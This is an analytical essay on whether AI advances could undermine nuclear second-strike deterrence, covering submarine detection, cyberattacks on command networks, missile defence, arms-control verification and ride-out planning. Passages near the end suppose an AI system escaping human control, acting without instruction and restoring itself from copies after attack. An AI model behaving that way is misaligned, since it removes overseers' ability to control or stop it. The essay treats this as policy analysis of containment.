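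Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles, are easier to photograph but can hide in tunnels or under bridges. AI could sort through satellite images and intercepted signals fast enough to narrow the search, and an attacker could then bombard the remaining area. Driving faster is a simple countermeasure. In the 30 minutes a missile takes to arrive, a launcher moving at 20 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square kilometres. At 40 kilometres an hour, the circle is four times as large, although roads and terrain would shrink both areas. Decoys and netting would also help. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may improve military deception and so help preserve nuclear deterrence.

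None of this helps a launcher that is still in its garrison. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime and send them out when tension rises. The launchers therefore depend on strategic warning. In an attack without warning, the attacker would know the position of every weapon except those on the few submarines at sea.

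Recent wars have shown that such weaknesses matter. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites Israel's attacks on Iranian missile forces and Ukraine's on Russian bombers, and argues that China's nuclear forces are more vulnerable than their numbers suggest. But neither operation disarmed its target, which a nuclear attacker would have to do to avoid retaliation.

### Disabling the command network

The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio stations. An attacker could destroy many of them with existing weapons, and AI could make mobile command posts easier to track. AI would do little against a bunker 700 metres down in solid rock, which could survive a direct nuclear hit even if its location is known. Airborne command posts have some protection because the curvature of the Earth limits how far away radar can detect them.

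A cyberattack is the more plausible use of AI, especially as governments replace old analogue equipment with digital systems. It could blind warning sensors or block orders. Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nobody can hack American nuclear weapons directly, because they are not on a network, but that the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable.

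The attacker would need to stay inside those systems until the day of the attack. A victim that found the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear war. The attacker also could not test its software on the real network, so it would have to practise on a model built from whatever it had learned about some of the best-guarded systems in the world.

Defenders can use several networks with different software and keep some equipment that is not digital. They can also arrange for retaliation without a fresh order, as Britain does with its letters of last resort and the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. An attacker would have to be sure that no order could get through and that no surviving commander would act on earlier instructions. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack would more likely delay retaliation than prevent it, giving the attacker extra time to hunt for submarines and launchers.

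A flaw shared by several networks would undo much of this protection, and a rival that found one would have strong reason to hide it. So the defender can't wait for a warning before making its networks different from one another. The designs are secret, so outsiders can't judge how well any country has done this.

### Intercepting the survivors

If an attacker could shoot down a few dozen warheads, it would not have to find every submarine. But the United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success, by Pimpale's figures. Firing four at one warhead gives a 96 per cent chance of stopping it (1 − 0.45⁴). At four per warhead, the 44 interceptors could target 11 warheads, with about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. To be 99 per cent sure of stopping 200 warheads, roughly the most that one submarine can carry, the United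 States would need 13 interceptors for each, or 2,600 in total. These calculations assume that the interceptors fail independently and that the enemy uses no decoys.

An enemy would use many decoys because they cost much less than interceptors. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it would need reliable data on both. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect rivals to hide that data or to stage misleading missile tests.

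Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released any decoys. But satellites keep moving, so most of them would be over the wrong part of the world at launch. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18. Pimpale proposes about 100,000. At the same ratio, that would be enough to destroy about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, or fewer if their engines burned out faster.

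Pimpale answers that the interceptors would only have to catch what the first strike missed, and that AI could make them very cheap. The argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of an interceptor with that of a missile. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defence loses, but if the interceptor costs $100,000, the attacker can afford more interceptors than its victim can afford missiles.

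To show that such savings are possible, Pimpale examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, sales and administration takes 21 to 22 per cent, and making and launching the rockets takes the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. Even if AI did all the other work for free, the total cost would fall only to between a third and a half of its current level. The interceptor in the example has to become ten times cheaper just to match the missile's cost. Cheaper components could make up some of the difference. An instrument that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may be worth only a few thousand. A tenfold saving is therefore conceivable, but these accounts do not show that it is likely, and the hundredfold saving in the example is much harder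 to believe.

A country facing such a defence could look for other ways to deliver its weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles, and a desperate government might smuggle a bomb into a port. The attacker would have to be sure it could stop delivery methods it had never seen.

Missile defence would also give the victim more notice than the other two routes. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years to build, and rivals could watch the launches. They would have no such activity to observe if a country used a better program to analyse existing sonar recordings or satellite images. Even a large project might be disguised, though. Pimpale suggests that a government could pass off nuclear weapons in orbit as a data centre in space.

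### How sure an attacker must be

Even a remarkably successful attack that destroyed 90 per cent of China's roughly 600 nuclear warheads would leave about 60. One that destroyed 99 per cent would leave about six.

Strategists disagree about whether such a reduction would matter. Many academics hold that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter any sane government. Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) similarly argues that a survivable force need only be sufficient, not superior. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, AI could weaken deterrence well before it made a perfect attack possible. The dispute is about how much loss leaders would accept, so better sensors cannot settle it.

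The attack would also have to work the first time, and although a navy can practise tracking one submarine, nobody can rehearse destroying an entire nuclear force. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's locations for every Chinese weapon enough to risk the country on them. A leader might also refuse to attack on moral or political grounds, as American leaders did when only the United States had atomic bombs. Pimpale thinks this restraint could weaken if accurate, low-yield weapons reduced the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

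These doubts offer real protection against a cautious government, but less against one that fears an attack if it waits.

### Forces that take decades to replace

Countermeasures work only if the defender introduces them in time. Generous and colleagues argue that defence planning has relied on science advancing at roughly the same pace as weapons are built. AI could speed up scientific progress while leaving the time it takes to build weapons almost unchanged.

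The main example is the Columbia class, the next American missile submarine. Construction of the first one formally began in 2020, and the cited schedule has it finished in 2031. The Navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century, so its designers had to guess what submarine hunters would be able to do 60 or 70 years later.

Scientific progress has already beaten such forecasts in other fields. One AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. If computers had kept doubling in speed every 18 months, faster hardware alone would have taken about 23 years to produce the same speedup, twice as long as it takes to build the first Columbia-class submarine.

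Weather forecasters had decades of records for training and checking their models. A navy has far fewer recordings of its rival's newest submarines, and it can confirm that a new method finds them only if it can find them some other way. Generous and colleagues list the identification of undersea vehicles among problems whose solutions are easy to check. That may be true of an algorithm tested on old recordings, but not of one that a government would rely on when risking nuclear war. They also acknowledge that they knew of no AI breakthrough so far that could undermine American military superiority.

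A country could also protect its submarines without replacing them. It could change patrol routes or deploy decoys in much less than 11 years, but this would not work against every discovery. Missile submarines are steel vessels about 170 metres long, and Stefanick notes that changes to the hull barely affect the wake they leave. If AI found a reliable way to detect that wake from far away, the country might need a different kind of nuclear force.

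Winter-Levy accepts that AI could open dangerous periods of vulnerability if it improves faster than other states can adapt. Pimpale estimates that turning a sufficient AI lead into a usable first strike would take two to five years. That is too little time to build a new class of submarine, but enough for simpler measures if the defender knows it needs them. The attacker's armed forces would also need time to test and adopt the new technology, and the estimate assumes they would do so faster than bureaucracies usually do.

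The defender's precautions can also be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib warn that governments that fear losing their ability to retaliate might let more officers launch weapons or build systems that fire automatically. Either step would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear-armed states seem less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are more confident in their second-strike capabilities, though he stresses that it is early to judge. False fears about a rival's AI could therefore do harm even if the forces were safe.

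### Buying time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats nuclear weapons as temporary protection. A rival's uncertainty about a first strike gives the weaker state time to improve its forces, which creates more uncertainty and more time. This cycle can continue only if the state has enough AI of its own to keep up.

By this reasoning, China's strong AI industry makes it fairly safe from the United States. Russia has a much larger and more varied arsenal than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its weapons would gradually become obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers would be in the most danger, since they have fewer warheads to hide and depend more on other countries.

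The leading state might never have to attack. It could build up overwhelming conventional forces and demand one concession at a time, each too small to justify a nuclear war. It could also damage its rival's industry with cyberattacks and deny responsibility. The essay compares this with the end of the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly under the cost of an arms race, without a military defeat.

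North Korea is a difficult case for this argument. It has been vastly poorer than its enemies for decades, and they still cannot make it give up what it cares about most. An enemy's greater wealth alone evidently does not wear down a determined nuclear state very quickly. But North Korea has little influence beyond its region, so its example is less encouraging for a government that hopes to remain a great power.

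Nobody knows how long a nuclear force would protect a state that has fallen behind in AI, and its government can use that time only if it knows it is behind. A state that mistook its rival's silence for a lack of progress could waste years.

### What nuclear threats can deter

Even a perfectly secure nuclear force protects against only some of the dangers an AI advance could bring.

| Danger | Would the threat of nuclear retaliation help? |
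|---|---|
| Invasion or a disarming attack | Yes, while enough weapons would survive |
| War over distant territory | Only if the stakes seemed worth a nuclear war |
| Open cyberattack that causes mass deaths | Possibly, if the culprit was known |
| Deniable cyberattack | Little, because the culprit could expect to escape blame |
| Theft of model weights | Little, because nuclear war would be an absurd response |
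| Economic displacement | No, because success in trade is not an attack |
| Accident | No, because nobody chose to cause it |
| Attack by a terrorist group | Little, because the group may have no territory to threaten |

Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. They also doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If China led in AI, it might win such conflicts with conventional forces while American territory remained safe.

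The boundary between the rows is uncertain. A leader might absorb heavy damage without using nuclear weapons, or react violently to something the attacker considered minor. This uncertainty gives attackers a reason for restraint, but a government cannot rely on it to protect its power grid. An attacker can also make the boundary harder to apply by hiding its identity, perhaps by spreading a disease that is slow to cause symptoms.

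An AI system that had escaped human control would be even harder to deter. It might have no population to protect, and it might be able to restore itself from copies after an attack. Generous and colleagues doubt that threatening retaliation would influence it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry that capable AI could make it easier for people to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Against such people, a government would need police, doctors and secure laboratories more than missile submarines.

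### States without nuclear weapons

Some countries without nuclear weapons rely on an ally's promise to defend them with its own. Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank that favours fewer military commitments abroad, argues that such promises are less credible when the protected country's fate is not vital to the ally. Japan's government, for example, has to consider whether an American president would risk a nuclear attack on Los Angeles to defend Tokyo. The question becomes harder if a rival's AI advance casts doubt on the safety of American nuclear forces.

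An American lead in AI could make US promises to defend allies easier to believe. If the United States could destroy most of an enemy's weapons, it would risk less by keeping such a promise. But the same capability would frighten the enemy into building more weapons or preparing to launch them sooner, and the ally might be among the targets.

Some of these countries could build their own nuclear weapons, but trying would be dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations has published a warning that nuclear proliferation is most dangerous when a country is about to succeed. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, before it had a bomb. A country that began a nuclear weapons programme out of fear of a rival's AI would give that rival a reason to strike during the years when the country was least able to retaliate.

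A state with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally has to rely on conventional defence and on making itself difficult to control after an invasion. The Taliban outlasted a far richer and better-equipped American force this way, although Afghanistan suffered two decades of war. Such a state is not much worse off than a nuclear power against theft, deniable cyberattacks and terrorism, because nuclear weapons do little to prevent them.

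## Where the analogy fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation. These works consistently point out large differences between the two technologies. AI is software, it changes quickly, and private companies do most of the development. It is also hard to inspect, and no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima has made governments agree about its dangers.

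Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because it gives people a vocabulary for discussing deterrence and stability, makes radical proposals easier to raise, and offers some warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it looked like a way to preserve the American lead. A plan for AI that locked in one country's advantage could fail for the same reason.

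This favourable view partly reflects how Hatz chose the works. The review covers only works that use nuclear experience to make recommendations about AI, and people who think the comparison is worthless seldom write such works. The review also has little on surviving a surprise. The works on strategy include the MAIM proposal to deter rivals by sabotage, but Hatz describes none that plans for surviving an attack.

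The think tank CIRSD lists several nuclear specialists who have advised against modelling AI governance extensively on nuclear governance. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives one of the main reasons, which is that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves, with superintelligence as a possible exception.

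The fact that AI capability varies by degrees is a good argument against copying the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but a poor one against borrowing from second-strike doctrine. Wohlstetter denied that owning ten bombs was enough to deter anyone. The value of a retaliatory force also varies by degrees, depending on how much of it would survive an attack. Second-strike planning relied on other features of nuclear weapons, many of which AI lacks.

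### A lead without an attack

A nuclear attack starts at a definite moment, and a ride-out plan is built around it. Planners must keep the force safe before the attack and decide on a response afterwards. An AI lead may never produce such a moment, since a rival could profit from its lead without attacking anybody.

CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack and warns that doing so invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Iskander Rehman similarly argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that everyone could see what had happened at Hiroshima, whereas a powerful AI might take years or decades to change an economy, as electricity did.

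The first superintelligence could arrive unnoticed. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe the result. Rehman doubts that there will be a comparable way to detect the first superintelligence.

But the nuclear balance could also shift without an attack. American silos lost much of their value during the 1970s, though planners could at least calculate the loss. Slow change also gives the side that is behind some time to respond, if it knows it is behind.

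*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on whether a slow approach is safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's remedy requires openness, but a government that thought it was about to pull ahead would give up openness first.

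Ride-out planning is still useful against sudden uses of AI, such as a cyberattack on hospitals. But it is almost useless to a country that is gradually losing its influence, because no event would trigger the plan.

### Defences that age while they wait

A well-maintained missile in an intact silo can do as much damage after 20 years as it could when new. A digital defence may lose its value much sooner. A program that recognises last year's intrusions can miss new ones, and a reserve model kept in a vault will still run as before but fall behind as rivals' models improve.

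Encryption has a further weakness with no nuclear counterpart. An attacker can copy encrypted files today and keep them until somebody finds a way to read them, which the American standards agency NIST calls "harvest now, decrypt later". By contrast, an improvement in Soviet missile accuracy in 1985 could not undo the protection a silo had given its missile in 1975.

Pruet and colleagues use encryption to show how much notice defenders have needed. In 1994 a mathematician published a method for breaking common forms of encryption with a quantum computer. Twenty-one years later, in 2015, NIST announced a competition to find replacements, and organisations then needed more years to adopt them. Defenders could have no notice of a mathematical discovery made in secret with AI.

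They also imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold. Suppose a navy has designed a submarine to stay hidden until 2085. At the old pace, researchers would need 55 years from 2030 to reach 2085's level of knowledge, but at ten times that pace they would reach it in mid-2035. Somebody would still have to build and deploy the sensors, which could take much longer than the research.

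Nuclear protection also became outdated. Wohlstetter and Hoffman expected their bomber shelters to be useful against missiles only until about the end of the 1960s. AI could also help the side that is hiding. Rehman points out that underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine and that AI could insert false pictures into a satellite feed. He expects any decisive lead in hiding or finding to be short-lived, but that is reassuring only to a country that can keep up.

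The difference is mainly in how quickly defences become outdated, and it affects some much more than others. Paper records and hand-operated valves age no faster than they did before AI, so money spent on them will probably hold its value better than money spent on defensive software. However, only the software might stop an attack from succeeding.

### Effects nobody can calculate

Planners could estimate how many MX missiles would survive a given attack, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for a capability that does not yet exist. Generous and colleagues write that no theory can predict what breakthroughs 100,000 AI agents working together on a supercomputer might make on a military problem.

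Past trends would have been a poor guide to progress in several sciences. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, predictions would have reached the accuracy of AlphaFold, the system that largely solved the problem, in the 2070s. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year when an AI system found nearly 400,000, which would have taken 160 years at the earlier rate.

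These examples are selected successes and leave out the fields where AI has achieved little. Pruet and colleagues quote researchers who think AI could slow science down by making flawed theories predict well enough that nobody replaces them. They also quote Microsoft's chief executive, whose goal is to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. Laser weapons and hypersonic missiles are also unpredictable, but experts do not disagree, as they do about AI, over whether these weapons will let small groups undermine states.

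Planners can avoid part of this problem by planning for the loss of a system instead of for a particular weapon. A hospital manager who switches off the computers for a day can count how many patients the staff still treat, and that number would be much the same whoever attacked and however they did it. Nuclear calculations were also less exact than they looked, because small errors in the assumed accuracy of the attacker's missiles greatly changed the estimate of how many of the defender's weapons would survive.

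This method measures how long a service can last, but not how long it needs to last. It also gives no cost-exchange ratio, because nobody knows what the attacker would have to spend to defeat the extra protection. It covers only the losses that somebody thought to test, so a hospital that can work without computers may still be unable to cope with an engineered disease that fills its beds.

### Resilience without retaliation

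A missile that survives a first strike can be used to retaliate, but a hospital's ability to go back to paper gives it no way to threaten an attacker. This kind of resilience can deter only by denial, which means persuading attackers that an attack would achieve too little to be worthwhile. Denial works badly when an attempt takes little money or effort.

Suppose a successful cyberattack would be worth 100 to the attacker and an attempt costs 1. Better defences cut the chance of success from 60 per cent to 6. The attacker's expected gain falls from 59 to 5, so the attack is still worth trying. In general, it is worth trying when:

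chance of success > cost of the attempt ÷ value of success

Denial alone would deter the cyberattacker only if it cut the chance of success below 1 per cent. For an invasion that cost 30, cutting the chance to 30 per cent would be enough, a much easier target to meet. A credible threat of punishment can deter the cyberattacker when denial falls short. A one-in-ten chance of losing 100 turns an expected gain of 5 into an expected loss of 5.

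An attacker may lose more than 1 by making an attempt, because it may be able to use a secret flaw only once. If it could have used the flaw later for something worth 20, it loses 21 in total, and denial works whenever the attempt's chance of success is below 21 per cent. This is a good reason to expect restraint from a rival with a few valuable methods, but a much weaker one if the rival's AI finds new flaws every day.

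A government can also retaliate with forces unrelated to AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller divides the ways to avert attacks on AI projects into making the attacks look futile, threatening punishment, and rewarding restraint. In the same collection, James Fearon recommends applying second-strike principles to conventional missiles. Submarines, trucks and bombers could carry the missiles, so an attacker could not easily destroy them all. Such missiles would give a government a less drastic response than nuclear war, but it would still have to find out who attacked.

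"Second strike" is therefore a misleading name for most of what AI planners could build. But their version has the advantage of being useful even if it doesn't deter an attack. A nuclear force that fails to deter an attack has failed in its main purpose, while a hospital that can treat patients without computers will save lives even if the attacker never considered that ability.

### An attacker without a name

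Satellites can trace a missile to its launch site, but an attacker using AI might leave no such evidence. There might even be no human attacker, because an AI system could act without being told to. Rehman notes that one of the great fears of the Cold War was the accidental triggering of a doomsday device, but such a device would have had no aims of its own.

A government could announce that it will hold owners responsible for whatever their AI systems do. That would give owners a reason to supervise the systems closely, but it could not stop a system that had already escaped. The threat could also turn an accident into a war if the owner was a nuclear-armed state.

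Defenders can start repairs before they have identified a suspect, as they can after any cyberattack. Ending the conflict is harder, because wars between states usually end when somebody orders the fighting to stop, and there might be no one who could give an uncontrolled AI that order. If its first attack did little damage, the AI would also have no obvious reason to give up.

Responders would then have to find and shut down the system while restoring services. Generous and colleagues recommend studying rogue AI in realistic conditions on an isolated machine, and preparing teams and equipment before any system escapes. They also worry that developers train AI on public discussions of how to detect and counter it, which they compare to giving an enemy the war plans.

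Ride-out is therefore only a partial answer to such an attacker. It keeps people alive while others try to contain the system, but nuclear doctrine contains little guidance on containment.

### Forces in private hands

Private contractors helped build American missiles, but the government decided how many to buy, where to put them and how much protection they needed. It has no such control over most AI. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out, AI development is spread over tens of firms and countries.

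Private companies also invest more in AI than the government does. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that private AI investment in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and say that the leading cloud companies were spending several times that on AI infrastructure in 2025. The Defense Department planned to spend about $140 billion that year on all research, development and testing. A company that can find other customers has less reason to accept expensive security requirements from the Pentagon.

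States have taken over private property in emergencies. Rehman notes that Abraham Lincoln took control of the telegraph network and requisitioned railways during the Civil War, and that the government controlled merchant shipping in the Second World War. In a war with China, a president could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel AI companies to help.

These precedents are less useful for planning without warning, because the governments acted after a war had begun. Officials can requisition a data centre in a day, but they cannot move it underground or give it a second power supply that quickly. The protection has to be in place beforehand, and a company that installs it pays the full cost while the rest of the country gets much of the benefit.

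A bargain in peacetime looks more promising. Rehman describes a proposal for companies to give the government earlier access to their best models and more information about them. In return, the companies could receive intelligence about foreign threats, computing on favourable terms, or the use of federal land with enough electricity for a large data centre. The technology does not prevent such a bargain, so private ownership is the easiest of these differences to overcome if a government is willing to pay or legislate.

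To apply second-strike doctrine to AI, the United States would still have to decide which companies it means to defend. It has not declared that it would treat an attack on a private AI laboratory as an attack on the country. Rehman considers this a dangerous gap in American deterrence, which a rival with more state control over its own companies might exploit.

### Weapons nobody can count

From the 1960s, American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos, and arms-control treaties limited launchers because each side could count the other's. The counts were never complete, but they gave planners a starting estimate.

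Unlike a nuclear missile, an AI model has no silo to identify it as a weapon. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are closely connected and often look identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences, such as separate hardware or watermarks for military systems. This might help members who want to reassure each other, but a government with a secret lead would have a strong reason to make its military work look civilian.

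The search for a breakthrough can also be cheap. Generous and colleagues imagine six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code, at a cost of $1.44 million in salaries. The researchers estimate that AI could generate and test a thousand new methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so the search can pay off even if an AI attempt is a million times less likely to succeed than the team's. This works only for problems where checking an answer costs little, but a search of that size would be invisible among a data centre's ordinary work.

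The usual reply to doubts about verification is to count chips, which are physical objects from a small number of suppliers. One work that Hatz reviewed argues that inspectors could make AI agreements about as verifiable as nuclear ones by concentrating on hardware. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, also thinks nuclear-style controls may suit dangerous AI that needs large resources and has physical assets to monitor. AI Frontiers is more doubtful, citing reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's advanced chips into China and the possibility that better methods will reduce the number of chips AI needs.

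Counting a rival's chips gives a rough upper limit on how much AI it can run, but not on how good that AI is. This is a bigger problem for arms control than for plans to ride out an attack, because a hidden submarine can still retaliate however many warheads the other side has.

Copying helps the defender as well. A second MX missile would have cost millions of dollars, whereas a second copy of a model's weights needs only storage and protection. But the copy is useless without chips to run it on, so a defender who wants spare capacity has to own spare chips, which a rival can count and attack.

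### Two kinds of secret lead

How much these differences matter depends on the kind of lead a rival has. One rival's AI might be able to find serious flaws in widely used software six months before anyone else's, and nobody outside the project might know until payment systems and hospital computers fail across the country. A second rival might also start six months ahead, but widen its lead every month because its AI is speeding up its own research.

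| What nuclear planners relied on | Steady six-month lead in cyberattack | Lead that widens every month |
|---|---|---|
| The attack is a distinct event | True once the rival strikes | Perhaps never true, since the rival can gain without striking |
| Protection keeps its value | True of manual fallbacks, less so of software | True of fewer defences each year |
| Planners can calculate the effects | Partly, because the damage begins in computers | No, because the rival's next capability is unknown |
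| Survivors can retaliate | Yes, if the rival has not disabled the weapons | Less and less certain |
| The attacker is a known state | Uncertain, but repairs can start anyway | Uncertain, and nobody may be looking for one |
| The government owns what must survive | No, which slows repairs | No, which also slows catching up |
| Each side can count the other's forces | No, but fallbacks do not need a count | No, so the defender may not know it is falling behind |

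Time is the main difference between the two cases. Suppose a rival finds ten serious flaws a month, and the defenders find the same flaws in the same order six months later. On the day of the attack, the rival knows of 60 flaws that the defenders do not. If the lead stays at six months, the defenders can find all 60 in that time, but the rival will have found another 60 by then, so the defenders are never completely safe, though the danger does not grow.

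The attack should also help the defenders catch up. They know the capability exists, they can study the code the intruders left behind, and they can use their best models to work on repairs. A fallback that lasts six months plus the time needed to install the repairs has a reasonable chance of carrying the country through the worst of the disruption.

If the lead widens, the defenders need longer to find the flaws used on the first day. Let w be the number of months by which the lead widens each month. The wait in months is:

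6 ÷ (1 − w)

When w is 0.5, for example, the defenders make half a month's progress for every month of progress the rival makes, so the wait doubles to 12 months.

| Lead widens each month by | Months until defenders can find the first flaws | Flaws only the rival knows by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 60 |
| Half a month | 12 | 120 |
| Three-quarters of a month | 24 | 240 |
| Nine-tenths of a month | 60 | 600 |
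| A full month | Never | Still growing |

The figures are invented, and a real rival would eventually find fewer flaws because software has a limited number of them. But a clinic that could use paper records for six months would struggle to do so for two years, and a bank could hardly do so for five years.

Riding out has a serious gap even in the easier case. Fearon thinks a country able to remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's command systems could gain a great deal on the battlefield, at least briefly. A rival might use its six months to seize an island, which the defenders would not get back by repairing their networks later.

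As the rival's lead widens, cyberattack also stops being the main worry. The rival could turn to weapons design or to hunting submarines, and Pimpale fears that a large enough lead would let one nuclear power disarm another. The rival need not hurry, because its position improves every month that nothing happens.

A government defending against an opponent with a steady lead loses little by waiting another month, so it has time to investigate and repair. If the lead is widening, the government has more reason to act soon, because every kind of action, including sabotage, will be harder later. Pruet and colleagues describe a similar contrast between two nations, one of them permanently behind in AI. The weaker nation has little reason to attack the other's projects if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but more reason if they bring a sudden and decisive advantage. A widening lead could start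 out gradual and eventually become decisive.

A planner might not be able to tell whether a lead is steady or widening. After four months, a six-month lead that holds steady is still six months, while one that widens by half a month each month is eight. Even the measured lag between publicly known models is uncertain by about three months, and estimates of a secret project's lead would be much rougher.

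Few leads widen indefinitely. Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project, and one of the works Hatz reviewed concludes that key AI ideas would leak even under security as strict as Los Alamos's, keeping rival teams close behind. Fearon adds that a new idea must go through engineering, factories and training before it becomes a military advantage. In the meantime, secure nuclear weapons would protect some countries from the worst outcomes.

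If none of these slowed the rival enough, the defender would move towards having no second strike, which is the position Tan assumes for the loser of an AI race. Its fallbacks would still protect patients and bank customers from particular attacks, but they would not close the gap with the rival. The government would have to choose between a risky attempt to stop the rival and a bargain whose terms got worse every month.
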